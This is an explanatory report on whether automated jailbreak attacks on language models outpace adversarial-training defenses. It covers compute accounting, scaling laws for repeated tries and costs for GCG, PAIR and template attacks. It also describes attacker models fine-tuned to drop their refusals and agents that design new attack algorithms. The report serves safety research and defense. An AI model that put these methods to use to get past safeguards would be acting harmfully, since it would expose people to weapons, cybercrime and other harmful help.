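# Whether automated attacks on language models scale faster than automated defenses

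## What it means for attack to outpace defense

Companies that sell access to large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer, and other people search for wordings that get the help anyway. Software can do much of the work on both sides. An attacker can run a program that tries thousands of inputs against a model, and a developer can run the same kind of program and train the model on the attacks that work. Progress on each side therefore depends partly on how much computation that side can buy. Attack outpaces defense if attackers make more progress than developers for the same spending on computation.

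### How a model learns to refuse, and how refusal fails

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. They pick up harmful abilities along with useful ones, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, so developers train them further to curb the harmful ones. In the simplest version of this further training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to imitate the pairs. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as widespread in industry. Preference training instead uses a better and a worse answer to the same request and pushes the model toward the better one.

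Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied several of these methods to the same untuned models and compared the attack success rate, the share of attempted targets on which an attack works within a stated budget. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the rate on one test set was 65.5% before safety training. It was 34.3% after imitation, 6.7% after imitation of examples that reasoned about why a request was safe or harmful, and 1.2% after preference training. On a different set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, the rate after preference training was still 21.8%. The model also refused more harmless questions worded to look dangerous, up from 6% before safety training to 59.6% after plain imitation or 34.4% after preference training. Xue and colleagues attribute such wrongful refusals to the training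 data, because the harmful examples also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to refuse those too.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers one reason why refusals fail. In the Llama and Gemma models it examines, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", so the models learn much less about how to stop an answer they have already started.

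A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is the person using the model. A universal jailbreak works on most or all forbidden requests to a model, so the attacker does not need a new method for each one. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert the model from the user's task. The user is often the victim, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the attack to phishing. NIST attributes the underlying weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

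Injections and jailbreaks can overlap. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who survey attacks on AI agents (systems that plan and use tools over many steps), count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. An injection that makes an assistant forward the wrong email may not break such a policy, because forwarding email is a permitted task. Training a model to refuse weapons questions would do little to stop that injection.

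### Searching, training and counting

The search methods an attacker can use depend on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights (its parameters) and gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the output. Black-box access means only being able to send queries and read replies, which is usually all that someone attacking a commercial service can do. Gray-box access falls in between, as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights.

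White-box and black-box attacks differ greatly in how much compute they use. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known white-box method in this research, needs the model's weights and a lot of compute. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran a version that used one gradient calculation and 128 trial evaluations of the model at every step. Black-box attackers can use ready-made templates, or have another language model rewrite each failed attempt, with a small fraction of that compute per step.

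Developers run such searches too. In automated red teaming, software or an AI model searches for attacks on a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. Adversarial training then trains the model on the attacks found so that it learns to resist them. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They used stronger attacks in later rounds because the model had begun to resist the earlier ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

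Researchers measure attacks and defenses on the same scale by counting FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. A model is usually estimated to use about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token it processes and 6 for each token it trains on, with the extra 4 used to compute gradients. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 2 × 7 billion × 200, or 2.8 trillion, FLOPs to process 200 tokens. Attack compute is the computation an attacker uses, and defense compute is what a developer uses to make a model resist attacks, including both the search for attacks to train on and the training itself.

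"Attack scales faster than defense" can mean at least three things. The first is that attack success rises when both sides double their spending on the same model. The second is that breaking models gets cheaper relative to defending them as the models grow. The third concerns which side pays more in total, given that a developer pays for training once and an attacker may pay again at every use. The answer can depend on the meaning, and people who disagree about the slogan sometimes have different meanings in mind.

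### If both sides double their spending

Take one model and fix a success rate, say 2%. Let D be the defense compute and A the attack compute needed to reach that rate. A simple relation between them is

A = cD^s

where c is a constant and the exponent s is the offense-defense slope (on a chart with logarithmic axes, it is literally the slope of the line). If s is 1, doubling D doubles A, and an attacker who also doubles spending ends up where they began. Above 1, the defender gains from a joint doubling. Below 1, the attacker does, and Howe and colleagues measured slopes below 1 at every model size they studied.

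Suppose s = 0.5. Doubling the defense compute then multiplies the compute an attacker needs for a given success rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. An attacker who has also doubled their compute now has 1.41 times what they need to maintain the old success rate, and can use the surplus to raise it. After ten joint doublings, each side uses 1,024 times as much compute, but the attack requires only 32 times as much, so the attacker has 32 times what they need. To hold the success rate steady, the developer would have to quadruple the defense compute every time the attacker doubled theirs.

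Attacks can still be expensive. The slope describes how the attacker's cost changes, but the size of that cost also depends on c and on how much the developer has already spent. The invented figures below keep s at 0.5 and vary only c.

| Defense compute D (FLOPs) | Attack compute A if c = 10^6 | Attack compute A if c = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^14 (a hundredth of D) | 10^20 (10,000 times D) |
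| 10^20 | 10^16 (a ten-thousandth of D) | 10^22 (100 times D) |
| 10^24 | 10^18 (a millionth of D) | 10^24 (equal to D) |

With the larger constant, attack takes more compute than defense up to 10^24 FLOPs, even though the slope favors the attacker throughout. Starting budgets can also delay the attacker. If the attacker has 10^18 FLOPs against a defense of 10^16 in the right-hand column, it has a hundredth of the compute it needs. Each time both sides double their compute, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.41, so the attack reaches the fixed success rate only after fourteen doublings, which can take years and leave both sides using about 16,000 times as much compute as at the start.

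The constant also depends on the attack. Against a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed about 400 trillion FLOPs per request to reach 50% success, while a template attack needed about 23 trillion. A developer who measured only GCG would overstate the compute an attacker needs by a factor of more than 17. The researchers borrow the term "work factor" from classical security, where it means the effort an adversary must spend to breach a system. They argue that a defender should aim to make even the easiest attack take more effort than realistic attackers will spend, which is a more modest goal than perfect robustness.

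### If the models grow

The discussion above holds the model fixed, but developers keep building bigger ones. A larger model takes more compute to run, so the compute needed for an attack tends to rise with model size even if the model is no more resistant. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% success on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The bigger model is about 15 times the size, so most of that increase seems to come from the extra compute needed to run it. For the template attack, the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold.

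Defending a larger model also takes more compute, so what matters is whether attack or defense compute grows faster. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed data released by Howe and colleagues to estimate the defense compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% or less. That compute grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute in that model family grows in direct proportion to size, so defense compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

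The attack in those tests ran for a fixed number of steps, and the compute per step grows roughly in proportion to model size. So where the defender's compute rose fourfold, the attacker's rose about tenfold, and the defender still kept the attack's success rate at 10%. This is evidence that growth can help defense, but it is narrow because the models only sorted spam from ordinary email, the largest had 2.6 billion parameters, and they faced the same type of attack they had trained on. The result is consistent with a slope below 1. On each model, the attacker may gain when both sides double their compute, while the whole line moves upward from one model to the next, so that the same D corresponds to a larger A. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

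### Paying once and paying at every use

In Howe and colleagues' accounting, D is the compute used for an entire course of adversarial training, and A is the compute used to attack a single input, with the attacker starting a new search each time. If D = 10^16 and A = 10^14, as in the table, getting one forbidden answer takes a hundredth of the developer's compute. Getting a thousand takes ten times the developer's compute, whether one person wants them all or a thousand people want one each. A defense that looks hopeless against a single attempt can therefore look efficient against large-scale abuse.

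A universal jailbreak changes the cost comparison because the attacker too pays for the search only once. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated in July 2026 the cost of finding one by random search through combinations of known techniques. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous domains. The average cost was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Spread over a thousand uses, $58 is about six cents per use, plus the ordinary price of the queries. The search found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives a lower bound on the cost but no upper bound. Attackers can spread the cost further if a method developed on one model also works on others.

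Some defenses also use compute each time they run. Mia and colleagues point out that many jailbreak defenses require running the model repeatedly or adding a separate safety model, and that an agent may repeat this overhead at each round of planning, tool use and checking. The developer must spend this compute on all traffic, including requests from honest users. A check that uses 10^11 FLOPs, applied to a billion requests, adds 10^20 FLOPs, ten thousand times the 10^16 used for training in the example. A fair comparison therefore needs each side's fixed compute and compute per use, the number of attacks, and the total number of requests.

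### What FLOPs leave out

FLOPs are a good candidate for the common unit. The count does not depend on whose chips run the attack or how well the software uses them, and Ehghaghi and colleagues note that one can convert it into energy, time or money with the right factor. They also concede that it ignores memory bandwidth, latency and how far a job can be split across machines. The last of these matters for a search in which each step depends on the one before, because extra chips do not speed it up.

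A bigger omission from a count of FLOPs is the skill and time of human experts. When Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 attacks that experts assembled from the same techniques, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. The experts' success rate was about 12 times as high for Grok and 26 times as high for Gemini. If expertise can replace that much search, a slope measured with automated attacks alone may misjudge how much compute a skilled team would need.

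Commercial services create other obstacles for attackers. NIST lists bans on malicious users, identity checks and query limits. An attacker with plenty of compute but only one account may be unable to use that compute, and replacing a banned account takes time and money. Developers also patch attacks that circulate widely, so a jailbreak that took a week to find may not work for long after its finder shares it.

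Defenses also have drawbacks for the developer that compute figures leave out, and the largest is probably wrongful refusal. A model that refused everything would take little compute to train and be almost impossible to jailbreak, but nobody would want to use it. A figure for defense compute therefore means little without the rate at which the defended model refuses harmless requests.

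## How attack success grows with the attacker's compute

The simplest way to turn compute into jailbreaks is to send the same request repeatedly. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 99 times may answer it on the hundredth try. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack that makes small random changes to a request and resends it until one version works. The attack's success rose smoothly with the number of tries. Attackers can also use compute to search for a better wording.

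### Trying the same request many times

Let P be the probability that a model answers a particular request safely on one try. If the tries are independent, the probability that all k of an attacker's tries fail is P^k, which falls exponentially with k for any single request. At P = 0.99, it is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

Researchers measure attacks on lists of requests, and P, the chance that a request withstands one try, varies a lot within a list. The share still unbroken after k tries is the average of P^k over all the requests, and the safest ones can keep that average high for many tries. For example, if half the requests have a 10% chance of being broken on each try and the other half have a 0.1% chance, the average chance is about 5%. If every request had that average chance, 100 tries would leave 0.6% of them unbroken. On the mixed list, 100 tries leave about 45%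 unbroken, almost all from the safer half.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defenses for Google's Gemma-2-9B on 100 requests, with 100 tries at each. One defense, called SAGE, has the model assess a request before answering it. The other is a separate classifier that screens requests. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and the classifier stopped 95.6%. If every request had leaked at the same rate, the attacker would have broken about 18 requests under SAGE and 99 under the classifier. The attacker actually broke 12 and 10, so the classifier's leaks must have come from a small set of requests. This is probably because a classifier returns the same verdict whenever it sees the same prompt, whereas SAGE's verdict is part of a randomly sampled reply and can change on each try.

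The formula also assumes that the tries differ. Zhang and colleagues found that in an early version of their tests the prompt never changed and the model ran without randomness, so a hundred tries would all give the same result. They turned on randomness and reran all the tests.

### Power laws and exponentials

What happens at large k depends on the safest requests, because the others fall early. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive two cases. In one, some requests are almost perfectly safe, and the share of requests whose risk per try is below a small number ε is about cε^ν, where c and ν are constants. After k tries, most of the survivors are requests with a risk below about 1/k, so the unbroken share falls roughly as k^(−ν), which is a power law. The exact result is

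average of P^k ≈ cΓ(ν+1) k^(−ν)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. It only changes the constant.

In the other case, even the safest request keeps some risk. If its probability of a safe answer is e^(−μ), with μ above zero, the unbroken share becomes

average of P^k ≈ cΓ(ν+1) k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

and the exponential factor soon dominates. The invented figures below start both cases at 40% unbroken after 100 tries and set ν to 0.5. In the right-hand column, every request has at least a 1% risk per try.

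| Tries | Unbroken share, some requests almost perfectly safe | Unbroken share, every request at 1% risk or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 200 | 28% | 10% |
| 400 | 20% | 1% |
| 1,600 | 10% | about 3 in 100 million |

In the middle column, quadrupling the number of tries halves the unbroken share, so reducing it to 1% would take 160,000 tries, compared with 400 in the right-hand column.

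Halder and colleagues tested Llama and OLMo models with and without an adversarial string added to the request. They call the string a prompt injection, but the user adds it, so the attack is a jailbreak. Without a string, success followed the power law. Strings found by automated search could push a weaker model into the exponential case, as happened with Llama-3.2-3B. Success against a stronger model, which they list as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law even with a string. They conclude that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. They reproduce both cases in a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which replies fall into clusters, some of them unsafe, and the added string shifts probability toward the unsafe clusters. Some requests remain almost perfectly safe when the shift is weak, but none do when it is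 strong.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both laws. Once the attacker has broken every request on a finite list except the hardest, the unbroken share is just that request's P^k, which falls exponentially whatever the wider population of requests looks like. Biroli attacked small Qwen2.5 models with 400 requests and up to 10,000 tries at each. The locally fitted exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries, so no single power law described the data. The curve became exponential once the hardest request dominated the unbroken share. This happened sooner on smaller random subsets of the list, as expected if the list's length causes the change.

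Biroli mostly added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the text and did not test optimized strings. A strong string could still remove near-perfect safety in the way Halder and colleagues describe, but a shift to exponential scaling on a list of a few hundred requests is weak evidence that it has. Biroli's mathematical model assumes that the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which makes the exponent grow slowly with the number of tries. If two language models have the same average difficulty, attacks on the one with the wider spread succeed on more requests in the first few tries but on fewer after thousands, so the better design depends on how many tries the developer expects attackers to make.

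### Forecasting a large attack from a small one

Testing a model with thousands of tries per request is expensive, and developers would like to predict the result from a hundred. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a method called SABER. It assumes that the success probability per try varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve for quantities between 0 and 1. One of the parameters, α, then plays the same role as ν above. After fitting α to the number of successes on each request in n tries, SABER forecasts the unbroken share U after N tries as

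U(N) = U(n) × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.5, the forecast share still unbroken after 1,000 tries is 40% × 0.316, or about 13%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each request's true success rate equals the observed rate, was off by 12.04 points on average. If a request has no successes in 100 tries, the simpler method predicts that further tries will never succeed. For random text changes against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method forecast 77% success and SABER forecast 89%, compared with an actual rate of 93%.

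The same experiments show that developers can misjudge which attack is more dangerous if they test each with only one try per request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes succeeded more often than random text changes when each had one try. By 15 tries the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 tries they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

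SABER is probably less accurate when it extrapolates further. When Biroli extrapolated from 100 tries to 10,000, estimates of the unbroken share based on the Beta assumption were off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 2 on another, while those from Biroli's own formula were off by about 1.2 on both.

A bigger problem for all these curves is that the judge, usually another language model, can be wrong about whether a reply counts as a success, and small errors accumulate over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, 1,000 tries per request will produce at least one false success on 63% of requests. Biroli ran two judges on the same replies, and one flagged 4.4% as unsafe while the other flagged 0.3%. Human readers agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), resending unchanged requests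 appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The figure fell to 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review.

Zhang and colleagues combined repeated tries with a disguise that presents the request as a programming task. Against Llama-3.1-8B with the SAGE defense, one try with the disguise succeeded 4.7% of the time, and 100 tries per request succeeded on 67 of 100 requests. Only 24 of those 67 produced operationally useful detail. Repetition clearly works, but this evidence suggests that headline success rates can be two or three times too high as a measure of usable harm.

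### Searching for a better wording

Repetition makes no use of what the attacker learns from failed tries, whereas search does. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four kinds of attack on a common FLOPs scale: optimization, self-refinement (a language model rewrites its own failed prompts), sampling many candidates and selecting among them, and genetic search, which recombines promising prompts. They fit a saturating exponential to each attack's progress. A curve of that kind has the form

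S = S_max (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where S is the success score, C is the compute used so far, S_max is the ceiling and C₀ sets how quickly the attack approaches it. With a ceiling of 80% and C₀ at 10 trillion FLOPs, an attacker reaches 51% after 10 trillion FLOPs, 69% after 20 trillion and 79% after 40 trillion. Beyond that, more compute for the same attack buys almost nothing, and the attacker needs a different attack.

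Attacks based on prompting tended to reach a given score with less compute than attacks based on optimization. One reason is that each optimization step takes a lot of compute. Tokens cannot change by small amounts, so gradients give only a rough guide to which token to change, and GCG, the white-box method, needs many trial evaluations. In the version that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran, the gradient and the evaluations in each step together took about as much compute as 131 passes over a prompt of roughly 100 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 180 trillion FLOPs, some 50 times what the model needs to write a 250-token reply.

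Lower compute use only partly explains the advantage of prompting attacks. When Wang and colleagues started both kinds of attack from the same prompt, the prompting attack's rewrites made more progress per move, plausibly because a language model can change the whole framing of a request in one step, while GCG swaps one token at a time. The prompting attacks were also among the stealthiest, so an attacker did not have to give up stealth to save compute.

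Gradient search needs less compute when the attacker also samples many replies to each prompt. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that one optimization step can use up to 100 times as much compute as sampling one more 256-token reply. Attackers who took 100 to 200 samples per prompt could match the harm of the usual method with far fewer optimization steps, in some cases using a hundredth of the compute. Measurements of gradient attacks that sample one reply per step therefore overstate the compute a sensible attacker would need.

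### Compute to break half the requests

Ehghaghi and colleagues give the most detailed accounts of compute per attack. For each step, they count the compute used to generate the target model's reply and to run a judge model on that reply. For GCG, they also count its gradient and trial evaluations, and for PAIR, another attack, they count a second language model that rewrites the prompt after each failure. The template attack picks at random from eight prewritten templates that disguise the request, so it uses no further compute. The researchers then plot a risk-compute curve for each attack, showing the share of requests broken against the average compute per request, and find the compute at which the attack breaks half the requests.

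They ran each attack on 200 harmful requests, with at most ten queries per request, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives the results in trillions of FLOPs for three sizes of Qwen2.5, with the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded after ten queries in parentheses.

| Model size (parameters) | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
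| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

Larger models were much harder to break with gradient attacks, but hardly any harder to break with templates. The success rates are firmer evidence for this than the compute figures, which include a judge that has 8 billion parameters whatever the target's size. A reply from the smallest model takes about 0.25 trillion FLOPs, so most of the 8.2 trillion must come from the judge. Attackers who read the replies themselves don't need the judge, and their compute would rise more steeply with model size than the template column suggests. The totals may also be too low. The paper reports judge inputs of around 2,000 tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter judge would need about 32 trillion FLOPs to process one of them.

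Further training sometimes made a model easier to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four released versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, each from a different stage of training. Templates succeeded on every request against the untuned version and on 50% after the model had learned to imitate good answers, but on 67% after preference training and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Across the same stages, PAIR's success rate went from 100% to 42%, 75% and 79%. The researchers suspect that the preference data contained few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers can displace careful refusals. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that preference training left Llama-3.1-8B much safer than imitation did, so the content of the training data probably matters more than the type of training.

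Reinforcement learning aimed at safety had mixed results. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the standard Qwen3-4B to 75% on a safety-trained version, but the template attack's fell only from 86% to 83%, and GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The safety training had used attacks in natural language, and the researchers think it did not carry over to the strange token sequences that GCG's gradient search finds.

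The protection from safety training also varied by topic. With templates, reaching 50% success on the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute for harassment and bullying, the hardest category, as for cybercrime, the easiest. For cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker got more success per FLOP from the safety-trained model than from the standard one. Uneven training data could explain this, since safety datasets cover some kinds of harm more than three times as heavily as others. Wang and colleagues found misinformation the easiest kind of harm to elicit across their models, so the most vulnerable category is not the same for every model.

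These experiments cover a narrow range. No model had more than 8 billion parameters, and GCG ran for only ten steps, though researchers often run it for hundreds. None of the attacks was adaptive, or designed around the particular defense it faced, and adaptive attacks would probably need less compute to succeed. An attacker can also develop a string on a small model and reuse it on a larger one, so that most of the compute is spent on the smaller model.

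### The cheapest working attack sets the price

An attacker can choose among all these methods, so getting a forbidden answer takes only as much compute as the least demanding method that works. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a defense that made GCG take ten times as much compute would not affect an attacker who uses templates. The attacker does not need to know in advance which method is best, because trying a method that needs little compute first, and using a more demanding one only when the first fails, adds little to the total compute.

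These attacks cost little to run. A data-center accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 can realistically sustain about 400 trillion FLOPs per second, so it could do GCG's 400 trillion FLOPs in one second and the template attack's 22.8 trillion in about 0.06 seconds. Real runs are less efficient. On Nvidia L40S cards, Ehghaghi and colleagues' GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests, or about 1 to 3 minutes each, and the other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds per request. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, GCG costs 3 to 10 cents per request and the others cost a cent or less. Raising the cost of a one-cent attack to $100 would take a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but growing the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed less than threefold.

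Commercial models are much harder to break, mainly because the attacks that need the least compute no longer work on them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using uncensored open-weight models to write the prompts. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

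| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search using the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Templates very similar to those that got small open models to comply with over 90% of requests almost never succeed here. Against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the attacker needs a search, in which it writes several prompts, reads the replies and develops the promising ones. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message with no feedback does nearly as well as that search, so an attacker needs less compute to get an answer from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5. Franco used a stronger attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the change, but it probably doesn't explain why the single message's success rate rose 18-fold while the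 search's less than doubled.

Some of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from empty responses, which it returned to 44% of the attempts in the two attacks that all three models faced. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which is compatible with these results because Franco counted success on one request at a time.

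More than half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, and few came at the third. Franco concludes that extra compute brings diminishing returns, which fits the saturating curves of Wang and colleagues. But the search stopped after three steps, so it cannot show what an attacker would gain from 300 steps, or from switching to a new method once the old one stalls. Switching is more worrying for a developer, because the limit on one method's success doesn't apply to the next. A new method that needs little compute, whether invented by a person or an AI agent, can reduce the compute needed by everyone who learns of it.

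## AI systems that find attacks automatically

An attacker with spare compute can run a known attack for longer or look for a better one. Running the same attack for longer usually brings diminishing returns, while inventing a better attack reduces the compute needed for every later use.

Execution compute is what an attacker uses to run attacks, and discovery compute is what it uses to invent them. If discovery takes F FLOPs and cuts the compute per use from A₁ to A₂, it pays for itself after n uses, where

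n = F / (A₁ − A₂)

GCG took about 400 trillion FLOPs per request on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A new method that took 100 trillion would save 300 trillion per request, so if the search for it used 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, the savings would equal that amount after 1,000 requests. Finding new attacks matters even more against a model that resists every known attack, because running those attacks with more compute would not help.

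### Language models as attackers

In attacks such as PAIR, one language model writes jailbreak prompts for another. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the attacker model's general ability matters. The study tested more than 600 pairs drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets, and in over 150 of them the target was a closed commercial model. The attackers used four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. Each pair's result was the success rate of its best method.

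Safety-trained models usually refuse to help attack other models, so the researchers first removed the attackers' refusals by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. The strongest attacker scored about 0.62, and targets became gradually harder to break as their scores approached that level, then much harder once they passed it.

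The fitted curve uses the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches a score between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' logits, and the success rate follows

logit(success rate) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

The median fit across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table applies it to some illustrative scores.

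| Attacker's score | Target at 0.4 | Target at 0.6 | Target at 0.8 | Target at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65% | 31% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 71% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 91% | 65% | 31% |

If an attacker's capability stays at 0.6 while targets improve from 0.4 to 0.9, its success rate falls from 65% to 2%. An attacker that always uses a model as capable as the target stays at 31%. The same curve implies that a deployed model that isn't updated becomes easier to break whenever a better attacker appears. The researchers advise companies to retest deployed systems after the release of a much stronger open model.

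Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective. They model a human as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 0.898. This is the weakest part of their argument, because an exam score is a poor measure of skill at jailbreaking, and people can use AI tools that improve along with the targets.

The company that trains an open-weight model pays for most of the improvement in an AI-based attacker, who pays only to fine-tune and run the model. Attack compute as defined earlier excludes that training, so the attacker can get stronger without any increase in A. But removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning usually requires its weights, so this kind of attacker has to use open models. If open models stay a fixed distance behind closed ones, the attacker's success rate should settle somewhere below 31% instead of falling toward zero.

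General capability doesn't fully explain which attacks succeed. Four early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers, probably because of heavier safety training, though later Llama models returned to the common trend. Newer models tend to have both higher capability scores and more safety training, so the study can't fully separate their effects. The attack method also matters, since a tree-search method called TAP stayed effective across larger capability gaps than the other three methods did.

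Specialized training can also make a weak model a strong attacker. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes attackers with 1 billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. The survey also covers *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), in which four general-purpose reasoning models jailbroke other models through conversation, with an overall success rate of 97%. An attacker can therefore succeed by using a more capable model or by training a small one better, and a curve based on exam scores reflects only the first.

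### Agents that write attack algorithms

An attacker model that writes prompts still follows a method that people designed. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had a coding agent design the method instead. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, started with 33 published attack methods and their results. It repeatedly proposed a new method, wrote the code, ran it on a GPU and used the result to choose the next experiment.

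All the methods search for a short string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen output, and nearly all the leading ones use the model's gradients. The agent's score was the loss, which measures how improbable the chosen output is under the model and is zero when the output is certain. Every method had the same limit on FLOPs per attack, so the agent could not improve its score just by running an old method for longer.

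| Target | FLOPs per attack | Best earlier method | Best agent-designed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 3 × 10^17 | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 10^18 | 82% | 100% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful request as safe, so an attacker would still have to get an answer from the model behind it. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two independent runs reached 75% and 80% with quite different algorithms, so the result didn't depend on one lucky run. Existing methods did worse, possibly in part because they apparently had no extra tuning in this test. An earlier abstract by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave 40% for the agent's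 methods and at most 10% for existing ones, so the size of the lead is more stable than the success rates.

Meta-SecAlign-70B was adversarially trained to resist prompt injection. In the test, the attacker had to make it print one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction, which is much easier than getting an agent to complete a harmful task. The attack-finding agent developed the winning methods in a separate run, where it tried to force three unrelated models to output random sequences of tokens. The methods therefore carried over to a new model and task, but they still needed the new model's gradients to produce each attack. The attack also fed tokens directly to the model, and some might be tokenized differently if an attacker sent them as ordinary text.

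These attacks use far more compute than the ones in the previous section but are still affordable. At the same assumed speed and rental price, 3 × 10^17 FLOPs takes about 12 minutes and costs around 40 cents, and 10^18 FLOPs takes about 42 minutes and costs $1.40.

Ordinary automated tuning did not match the agent's results. The researchers used a program called Optuna to adjust the settings of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials for each. The lowest loss in those 2,500 trials on the random-token task was 1.41, which means the model typically gave each desired token a probability of about 24%. The agent beat that loss by its sixth experiment and eventually reached 0.12, a typical probability of about 89%. Optuna could only change a method's numerical settings, while the agent could also rewrite the method.

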